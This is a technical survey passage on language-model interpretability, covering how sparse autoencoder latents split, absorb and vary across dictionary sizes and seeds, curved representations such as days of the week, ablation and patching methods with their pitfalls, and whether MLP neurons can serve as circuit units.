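To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should shift along the new one's direction. They found more of this movement than random directions would produce in SAEs of every size they tried, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more in those with 4,096 or fewer. However, the test can't easily distinguish hedging from splitting. If a latent for mathematics represents the average of algebra and geometry, adding a latent for algebra will also move the mathematics latent towards geometry.

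Limiting the number of active latents, L0, can make an SAE mix features even when its dictionary is the right size. Suppose two orthogonal features each occur alone on 20 per cent of inputs and together on another 20 per cent, and an SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. If each latent points along a different feature, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are active, and its average squared error is 0.20. If the second latent instead points along (0.53, 0.85), a mixture of the two features, the error falls to 0.08, so the SAE learns the mixture.

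Allowing too many active latents doesn't help either, because the SAE can then rebuild the activations from combinations that don't match the features. In work from 2026 that Shi and colleagues discuss, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found problems with both too many and too few active latents, and concluded that many commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. The spelling experiments also suggest that no single L0 is right, since the latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half.

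Matryoshka SAEs are meant to keep general and specific features apart by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, then a larger part, and so on. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, this reduced absorption from 49 to 5 per cent and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. But the first part is itself a narrow dictionary, so hedging is worse there.

### Different sizes and different seeds

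If these errors were small, dictionaries of different sizes should still largely agree. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Adding a latent that resembled an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because it then included the same information twice. Adding a latent without a close match usually improved the reconstruction. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-latent dictionary had nothing similar. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, not just coarser versions of large ones.

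Larger dictionaries are more complete, but many of their latents seem to combine several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the writing directions of 49,152 latents from GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

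This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations like "blue square", but it doesn't show that the Einstein latent is only a combination of its parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German physicists. Shi and colleagues also point out that the meta-SAE analyses only the SAE's weights, so it doesn't show which parts GPT-2 uses.

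Two dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the matches as close as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner for its reading and writing directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

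Only 42 per cent of 32,768 latents were shared between SAEs in Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. The proportion of latents unique to one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of each one's latents still appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a single SAE can miss features that people would find interesting, or another SAE can divide up the same information differently.

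How much two SAEs agree depends on their design and training. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, after longer training, and in SAEs with an L1 penalty instead of the TopK rule. In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94 per cent of latents in a dictionary of 3,072, although they compared only the writing directions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust to changing the seed.

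The latents that don't recur may matter less than one would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Most of the unstable ones responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect individually. But together they covered much the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run, so they weren't simply noise.

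### Why doesn't good reconstruction settle the matter?

The coloured shapes are the simplest example of why a low error isn't enough. The dictionaries with six and nine latents both have zero error, so the choice between them depends only on the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the wrong one.

Sometimes even the penalty doesn't determine a unique set of latents. Suppose part of the activations spreads evenly in all directions over a plane. If we rotate all the latents in that plane by the same angle, neither the error nor the penalty changes. Training runs with different seeds will then find the same plane but divide it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where the SAEs recovered a known subspace but learned different latents inside it.

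A dictionary becomes easier to identify if each feature often occurs without the others. The activations on those inputs lie along the feature's direction, so a single latent in that direction can reconstruct them. This is why theorems on identifying features assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues, in which even the best possible SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues proved that a modified SAE can recover features, but only for activations that follow a particular statistical model. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet these conditions.

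The storage theorems from earlier in this report don't settle whether features have a natural size. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, for example, prove when a layer's feature values can be recovered, but they assume the feature directions are already known. Their colour example also takes the directions for red, green and blue as given.

Researchers can learn more if they can choose the inputs. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Liu on functions that are sums of terms, each depending on the input only through its dot product with one direction. Researchers who can query such a function can recover these directions under fairly mild conditions, even if there are more directions than dimensions. Each output of an ordinary MLP layer is a sum of this kind. But the recovered directions would be the neurons' incoming weights, which researchers can already read from the network, not the features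 that the layer represents.

### Circles and curves

All these methods assume that a feature is a single direction, but some representations don't fit this. The best-known example is the days of the week. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found planes in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B where the days lie on a circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues also replaced only the part of the activations in the circle's plane with values from another prompt. On simple calendar questions, this had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activations.

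The circle therefore carries most of the information that the model uses for these questions, though the experiment doesn't show that the model calculates by moving around it. Finding a clear circle in a model isn't enough to show that the model uses it this way. GPT-2 small has one but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. A circle of days might also come from seven correlated features, one for each day, like the circle of months that Prieto and colleagues obtained.

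An SAE can describe the days of the week with seven latents, one per day, but the order of the days then appears only in how the latents' directions are arranged. A smooth curve is harder to divide into latents because it has no natural number of pieces. Suppose activations lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time. If its latents point in evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is as follows.

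| Latents around the circle | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 |

Doubling the number of latents reduces the error to about a quarter, but no number of latents removes it completely. If the SAE can use two latents at once instead of one, four are enough for an exact reconstruction, with a positive and a negative latent for each axis. The number of latents a trained SAE uses for the circle therefore depends on the dictionary size and the sparsity setting, even though the circle occupies only two dimensions. Rotating all the latents together doesn't change the error, so different seeds can divide the circle at different points.

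Trained models show the same pattern. Shi and colleagues describe a counting task studied by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, in which a language model represents a number of characters as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional space. SAE latents divide this curve into segments, each covering a range of counts. Bhalla and colleagues, also in 2026, examined curved representations in Llama-3.1-8B using five types of SAE. The reconstructions kept improving as they allowed more latents, even well beyond the number of dimensions the curve needed. On the curve for years, some latents responded to particular decades and others to the last digit. Someone who read only one latent's description could easily mistake a piece of the curve for a separate feature.

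### What the latents leave out

SAEs also fail to explain part of the activations, which researchers sometimes call dark matter. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a formula to the unexplained share, which Shi and colleagues report as

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for about a million. Taken literally, it also says that no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6 per cent, but that extends the formula far beyond the sizes that Engels and colleagues measured.

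Much of the error is systematic. A linear regression on the original activations predicted the error vector with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. It predicted the squared size of the error even better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

At a fixed L0, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same. The predictable part may therefore include features that a larger dictionary would find. The rest is harder to explain. Some of it may be information spread over many directions on every token, which a sparse dictionary isn't suited to represent, and some may come from the SAE itself. Gao and colleagues tested the first possibility by training SAEs on unstructured random data. Doubling the dictionary reduced the error by only about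 3 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-2's activations. If activations contain a similarly unstructured component, larger dictionaries would barely reduce the error it causes.

The model seems to use what the latents leave out. Engels and colleagues found that removing either part of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with transcoders that had 10 million latents in total, and traced how information flowed from the input to the prediction. About 39 per cent of the influence they measured passed through the error terms. Any list of features based on these latents would miss a large part of the computation.

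### Fixed units, a hierarchy or a choice?

These failures don't rule out a fixed set of units. SAEs split and absorb features in toy models where the correct list is known, so we would expect the same problems whether or not a language model has such a list. The spelling experiment is evidence for at least one unit that the SAE broke up. The "starts with S" direction affected the model's answer for "short", even though the SAE's latent for S was off. But the researchers found that direction by training a probe for a property they chose in advance. Experiments like this can show that a particular feature exists, but not that the network's features form a complete and unique list.

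Paulo and Belrose prefer to think of features as a hierarchy, in which activation space can be divided into categories and those into narrower ones. The base64 latents and the two latents for L fit this well. But splitting alone is weak evidence for a hierarchy, because the sparsity penalty can cause it even when the network has no narrower features. Einstein and the blue square also belong to several categories at once, which a simple tree can't represent. The case for a hierarchy would be stronger if later layers used the broad and narrow features differently. For instance, changing "starts with an uppercase L" might affect how a model capitalises a word but not how it spells it. GPT-2's SAE used ten or more latents for the order of two names, and Shi and colleagues found no study that had tested whether these have distinct roles.

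Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes to see which suits the task. This is sensible advice, since somebody who wants to know whether a text is about chemistry needs a broader latent than somebody looking for a particular element. But the network also constrains the choice. A latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" misrepresents the network whatever the task, and seven separate latents for the days of the week obscure an order that the network seems to use.

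Some features probably have a natural size, but that size varies between features. A single direction seems right for the first letter of a word, and a plane may be right for the days of the week. For most latents, nobody has done the experiments that would show whether each one functions in the network as a single unit, part of a larger unit or several units.

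## What happens when neurons or directions are switched off?

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength. On their scale, a successful probe supports only the weaker claims, and the stronger ones need an intervention. The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces part of a network's activity with another value. The result depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network responds.

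### Three ways to ablate a neuron

- Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the neuron's value on another input, usually a random one. Activation patching does the same with a chosen input, such as a sentence that differs in one name.

All three kinds of ablation also work for a direction v of length one. Zero ablation subtracts (v · a)v from the activation vector a, which removes only the part along v. Resample ablation then adds (v · a′)v, where a′ is the activation vector from the other input.

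The two-neuron layer from earlier shows how much the choice matters. The next layer reads ab as ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), cd as ReLU(n₁ − n₂) and ef as ReLU(n₂ − n₁). Suppose exactly one pair is on at a time and all three are equally common. Neuron 1 is then 1 for ab and cd and 0 for ef, so its mean is 0.67. After we ablate neuron 1, the average reading for the pair that is on, which should be 1, is as follows.

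| Pair that is on | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cd | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ef | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under zero ablation, neuron 1 appears essential for ab and cd and irrelevant to ef. The other two methods impair ef most. Neuron 1 is already at 0 when ef is on, so setting it to 0 changes nothing. But the next layer depends on that 0 to distinguish ef from ab, and a higher value makes ef resemble ab.

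Zero ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every input, it works like a bias and carries no information about the input. Setting it to 0 may still do a lot of damage, while mean and resample ablation leave it at 5 and do none. Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never takes, such as 0.67 for neuron 1, and later layers may respond to that value in ways they never do on real inputs. Resample ablation uses only values the neuron actually takes, but it can still produce combinations of activations that never occur on real inputs.

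### What ablation can miss

Ablating a whole neuron affects all its roles at once. Setting neuron 1 to 0 disrupts both ab and cd, so the neuron contributes to both, but we can't tell whether it has two roles or one broad one. Ablating only some of its inputs would be more informative. The damage can also be misleading, because with neuron 1 at 0, the activations for ab become (0, 1) and the next layer detects ef instead of nothing.

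Ablating an important neuron can have little effect if other parts of the network compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron adds 3 only when the first is ablated. Ablating the first neuron then lowers the score by only 1. If we also hold the later neuron at its original value, the score falls by 4.

Self-repair happens in language models too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues from the same year, in which normally dormant backup behaviour in later layers hid the importance of an ablated component. GPT-2 small has backup attention heads for indirect object identification, the two-name task described earlier. When researchers ablate the heads that normally copy the name, the backup heads partly take over.

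### Do selective units matter in vision models?

An early dispute about ablation concerned image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of images:

selectivity = (mean activation on the favourite class − mean activation on the other classes) / (sum of the two means)

They then ablated units and found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy the network lost. A unit that looked like a clean detector for one class was no more important than a unit with no obvious preference. This cast doubt on the study of selective units, since the units that are easiest to interpret might not be the ones that matter. They also found that networks that had memorised randomly labelled images depended more on individual units than networks that generalised well.

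Zhou and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and also measured accuracy on each class. They confirmed that selectivity hardly predicts the effect on overall accuracy. But removing a single unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity did help predict these drops. With 1,000 equally common classes, cutting accuracy on one class from 80 to 40 per cent lowers overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

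The two results are therefore compatible. Averaging over all inputs hides the effect of a specialised unit, so researchers have to measure its effect on the inputs where it is supposed to matter.

### A neuron for French

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for specialised neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, linear probes that use at most k neurons, to detect over 100 properties of text. If a probe works with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the property. If it needs several, the property may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler properties. A probe for living female soccer players, for example, might combine separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer".

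In the early layers, they searched for neurons that detect any of 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. Many single neurons seemed to detect one of these compounds almost perfectly, until the team tested them on more text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" but also to many different unrelated phrases. Of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

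In another model, however, the summed activations of three polysemantic neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations the team observed. Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because a token can complete only one of them at a time. The early layers also had large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, as toy models with many sparse features do. This evidence fits superposition, but it comes from probes and weights, so it doesn't show that later layers combine the same three neurons.

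In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found what they call context neurons, which are active throughout a particular kind of text. These included neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use the same keyword.

Ablating a single context neuron, by setting it to zero on every token, raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely affected other kinds of text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2 per cent. That model has about 44 times as many neurons, so each one may contribute less. The smaller effect could also come from self-repair, where other parts of the model compensate for the missing neuron. Ablating one neuron can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers who look for circuits made of neurons ablate many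 together.

The damage to French is good evidence that the smallest model uses this neuron. The lack of damage to other text is less informative, because the neuron is hardly active there, so setting it to zero changes little, as with neuron 1 and ef. A better test would be to give the neuron the value it usually has on French text in the middle of an English text. If the model then started to predict French words, that would indicate that later layers use the neuron as a signal for French.

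Even this would not show that the neuron represents only French. It also responds to French names in text written in other languages, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that a sufficiently rare second feature would be almost impossible to rule out.

### High variance, little effect

Researchers often look for important directions by finding those along which activations vary most. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes how this method fails for the highest-variance direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream before layer 10. That direction's variance is high mainly because activations at the first position of each text are extremely large.

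The team resample-ablated this direction at every position after the first, replacing each activation's component along it with the component from another text. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 highest-variance directions. The model therefore barely uses the exact value of this component at those positions.

An ordinary SAE nevertheless reproduced the component accurately, because its training rewards low reconstruction error whether or not the model uses what is reconstructed. The team found a cluster of 593 of its latents that pointed partly away from this direction. They also trained an SAE end to end, requiring it to preserve the model's predictions and the activations in later layers. This SAE had only two latents in the same region. It reproduced the component almost perfectly at the first position (correlation 0.996)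 but poorly elsewhere (0.262).

At layer 6, an end-to-end SAE of this kind needed about 37 active latents per token, compared with 69 for an ordinary SAE that raised the model's loss by slightly more. So some of the latents in an ordinary SAE seem to describe variation that has little effect on the output. The high-variance direction may still matter, because much of its variance comes from the contrast between the first position and the rest, and the ablation wasn't applied to the first position.

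### Low variance, large effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the study calculates a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. The vectors are calculated by measuring how small changes in a layer affect the final activations, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

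The researchers also made a vector for each concept by recording the activations just before the model answered a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

In the main test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped the chosen item for another, such as rugby for soccer, at every token position. Each replacement was outside the model's ten most likely answers before the swap. The table shows the share of trials in which the replacement reached the top five.

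| What the researchers swapped | Replacement in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |
| The two items' own J-lens vectors | 88% |

The remainder might have its small effect indirectly, by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-lens directions. To check, the researchers held the activations along the relevant J-lens vectors at their original values throughout the model, which is the same precaution as holding a backup unit fixed. The effect then fell to zero.

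The comparison exaggerates how much the J-lens part contributes in normal use, because the researchers gave every change the same magnitude, whereas the J-lens part of the original concept vectors is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The task also favours the J-lens part, since J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that affect what the model says. The remainder may well matter for other tasks. When the researchers suppressed the J-lens part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

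### Waking a dormant pathway

Sometimes changing a direction has the desired effect even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network with one input, x, and three hidden units, whose activations are h = (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first unit, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

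Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in the activations for an input of 5, (5, 0, 5), along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two vectors differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5, as if the input had been 5. The direction seems to carry the input, although it doesn't involve h₃. The patch activates h₂ because the two inputs give different values of h₁. If we patch h₁ and h₂ completely, the activations are (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

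The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names in indirect object identification. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original preference. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

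| What they patched | MLP neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP layer, the trained direction has a large effect, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. Most of the direction's effect depends on a component that the layer's outgoing weights map to zero. Such components are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

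The direction in the residual stream holds up much better. Its disconnected part here is the part that the name-copying attention heads don't read, and the direction has nearly the same effect without it. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them had helped develop. They argue that these effects are simply facts about the geometry of representations, and that even the obviously correct direction in the toy network counts as an illusion under the test. They split the axis for h₃, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Patching with only the second vector changes the output from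 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 80 per cent of the effect disappears.

The vector in this calculation is shorter than length one. Patching along a direction requires rescaling it to length one, which makes the output 5 and restores the whole effect. But the misleading direction also keeps its whole effect under this test, because the output depends on only one direction and both patches reduce to patching that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network.

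Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer can give the misleading direction the role of h₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are different parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also object that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer, since patching three such components together would change it.

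The result for the whole layer is stronger evidence than either argument. If the layer normally carried the order of the names to the output, replacing all its activations should have moved the answer in the same direction as the trained patch. Two parts of the layer could both carry the information and cancel each other out. But the same would then have to be true of almost every MLP layer between two parts of the model that exchange a feature, which Makelov and colleagues find implausible.

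### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching everything. Let Δ be the difference between the two activation vectors, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length one changes the output by about

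(w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of patching each direction in a full orthogonal set add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching everything. So one direction can have a larger effect than patching everything only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching everything changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.21, and patching along the direction at right angles to that changes it by −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than patching everything because it also moves the activations along the second axis, on which the two inputs don't differ. If w = (0, 1), patching everything has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction activates the dormant pathway and changes the output by 0.5.

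A method that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on fourteen models, patching the last activation vector before the output. With its usual cross-entropy loss, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole vector on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, training DAS to match the effect of patching the whole vector.

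The same reasoning probably applies to GPT-2's residual stream, where the trained direction scored 140.7 per cent and the whole stream scored 123.6 per cent. The direction seems to represent the order of the names, but the extra 17 points are more likely to come from how DAS trained it than from anything the network does on real sentences.

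## Can neurons serve as the units after all?

Dunefsky and colleagues needed far fewer transcoder latents than neurons on the task about years in GPT-2 small. Results like this led many researchers to build circuits from latents. More recent work suggests that neurons did badly in some comparisons because researchers measured them at the wrong point in the layer or ranked them with a poor method.

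### Making verbs agree

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. In each pair, one sentence has a singular subject and the other has a plural subject.

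They measured the model's behaviour by m, its score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. To test a circuit, they mean-ablated every neuron outside it and left the attention layers running. This requires four values of m, each averaged over the test sentences:

- m(all), with the whole model intact
- m(none), with every neuron ablated
- m(circuit), with only the circuit's neurons intact
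- m(rest), with only the circuit's neurons ablated

The two scores are then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Suppose the four values are 5, 1, 4.6 and 1.4. The faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9, and the completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness helps detect backup units. If other neurons could do the same job, the circuit alone would still work, but ablating it would have little effect.

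The team chose a circuit by giving each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on m, and keeping the neurons with the highest scores. They first computed the scores with integrated gradients. This method moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other. It averages the gradient of m over the steps and multiplies that average by the total change in activation.

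### Before or after the outgoing weights?

Earlier circuit studies treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons. This output comes after the down-projection, which multiplies the neurons' activations by their outgoing weights. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller at similar levels of faithfulness and completeness.

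A neuron might, for example, add the same amount to each of 100 output coordinates that matter equally to the answer. That one neuron would carry the whole effect, but recovering 90 per cent of it from the outputs would take 90 coordinates. Consistent with this, attribution scores for activations were more spread out than those for outputs, with more extreme values, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The team attributes this to the nonlinearity, which gives the activations a privileged basis that the outputs lack. They found a similar hundredfold difference in Gemma 2 2B.

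With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Relevance patching, the method described in *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), closed the remaining gap. RelP runs the model normally, but when calculating gradients it treats as constants the attention pattern and the factor by which each normalisation step and each nonlinearity scales its input.

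Gated neurons need a further correction because they multiply two sums. If the sums are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each sum by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves these gradients so that the contributions add up to the actual product. It needs only one backward pass, while the team's version of integrated gradients needed ten. *RelP* reports that, on indirect object identification, its scores predicted the effects of activation patching better than ordinary gradients did.

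With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to the number of SAE latents required. The simplified gradients affected only which neurons were chosen, because the tests used the original model. The comparison slightly favors latents, because an SAE's entire reconstruction error could be included in the circuit as an extra unit.

This is good evidence that a few hundred neurons carry most of the difference between singular and plural subjects. We learn less about what else the model does with these sentences, because the averages used for ablation appear to come from the task's own sentences, so the ablated neurons still supply whatever those sentences have in common. Faithfulness is also a ratio of averages, so a circuit whose effect is too large on some sentences and too small on others can still score 1.

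The circuits look less sparse when we count connections instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. A person could read descriptions of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but could not follow that many connections.

### From Dallas to Austin

The second case study used the chat version of the same model and 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In an earlier study of another model, Lindsey and colleagues had found groups of transcoder latents for these steps.

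For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. Using automatically written descriptions of these neurons, they picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Two groups responded to the words "capital" and "state", two represented Dallas and Texas, and two made the model name a capital or say "Austin". The six groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues found.

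They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Rescaling just one neuron from the "say a capital" group to between zero and twice its normal activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

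The team chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and chose a suitable factor for each group. The experiment therefore shows that some neurons have these roles, but not that the other 234 are equally easy to understand. The result for the single neuron is stronger evidence, because that neuron had a similar effect across many questions.

### A small circuit can contain mixed neurons

Neurons in a sparse circuit can still have more than one meaning. In the two-neuron layer from earlier, neuron 1 responds to both ab and cd. Suppose we test the layer only on inputs where either cd is on or nothing is. Neuron 2 is then always 0, so mean-ablating it changes nothing. Neuron 1 alone is a circuit for cd with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, yet it still responds to ab. The test can't detect this because none of its inputs include ab.

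The agreement circuits contain neurons like this. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit for sentences like the one about secretaries, made up of 500 units, each a neuron at a particular token. One neuron in layer 19 has negative activations on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less consistent, but many occur on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". We could reasonably call it a plural neuron on the agreement task, but on text in general that description would leave out its positive activations.

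### Two input directions for one neuron

The two meanings of the layer 19 neuron have opposite signs, which is possible because Llama's neurons are gated. With w₁ and w₂ as the two lists of incoming weights, the activation of such a neuron is

a = σ(g) × u, where g = w₁ · x and u = w₂ · x

The nonlinearity σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For SiLU, the nonlinearity used in Llama, σ(3) is 2.86 and σ(−3) is −0.14. If w₁ is (1, 0) and w₂ is (0, 1), four inputs of equal length give very different activations.

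| Input | g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | −0.4 |
| (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 0.4 |

Only the first two inputs activate the neuron strongly. The first lies along w₁ + w₂ and produces a positive activation, while the second lies along w₁ − w₂ and produces a negative one. A positive activation adds the neuron's outgoing weights to the layer's output, and a negative one subtracts them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that strong activations of real neurons mostly follow this pattern, with both signs about equally common. They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

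This makes some polysemantic neurons less of a problem, since later layers can distinguish the two roles by sign. But a neuron can't play both roles on the same token, and either sign may still have several meanings.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Latents may score better than neurons partly because they are so rarely active. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, removed this advantage by keeping only the largest neuron activations in a layer. They evaluated the result on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, and with human judges. Neurons treated this way can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. But SAEs with partly random weights also do well on several such benchmarks, so equal scores don't show that either neurons or latents are the right units.

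Shabalin and Piotrowski instead compared the units' weights. They define a neuron feature as a transcoder latent that closely matches a single neuron. The latent's reading direction must have a high cosine similarity with one of the neuron's two input directions, and its writing direction with the neuron's outgoing weights. The threshold is usually 0.6 or 0.7, which random directions would almost never reach.

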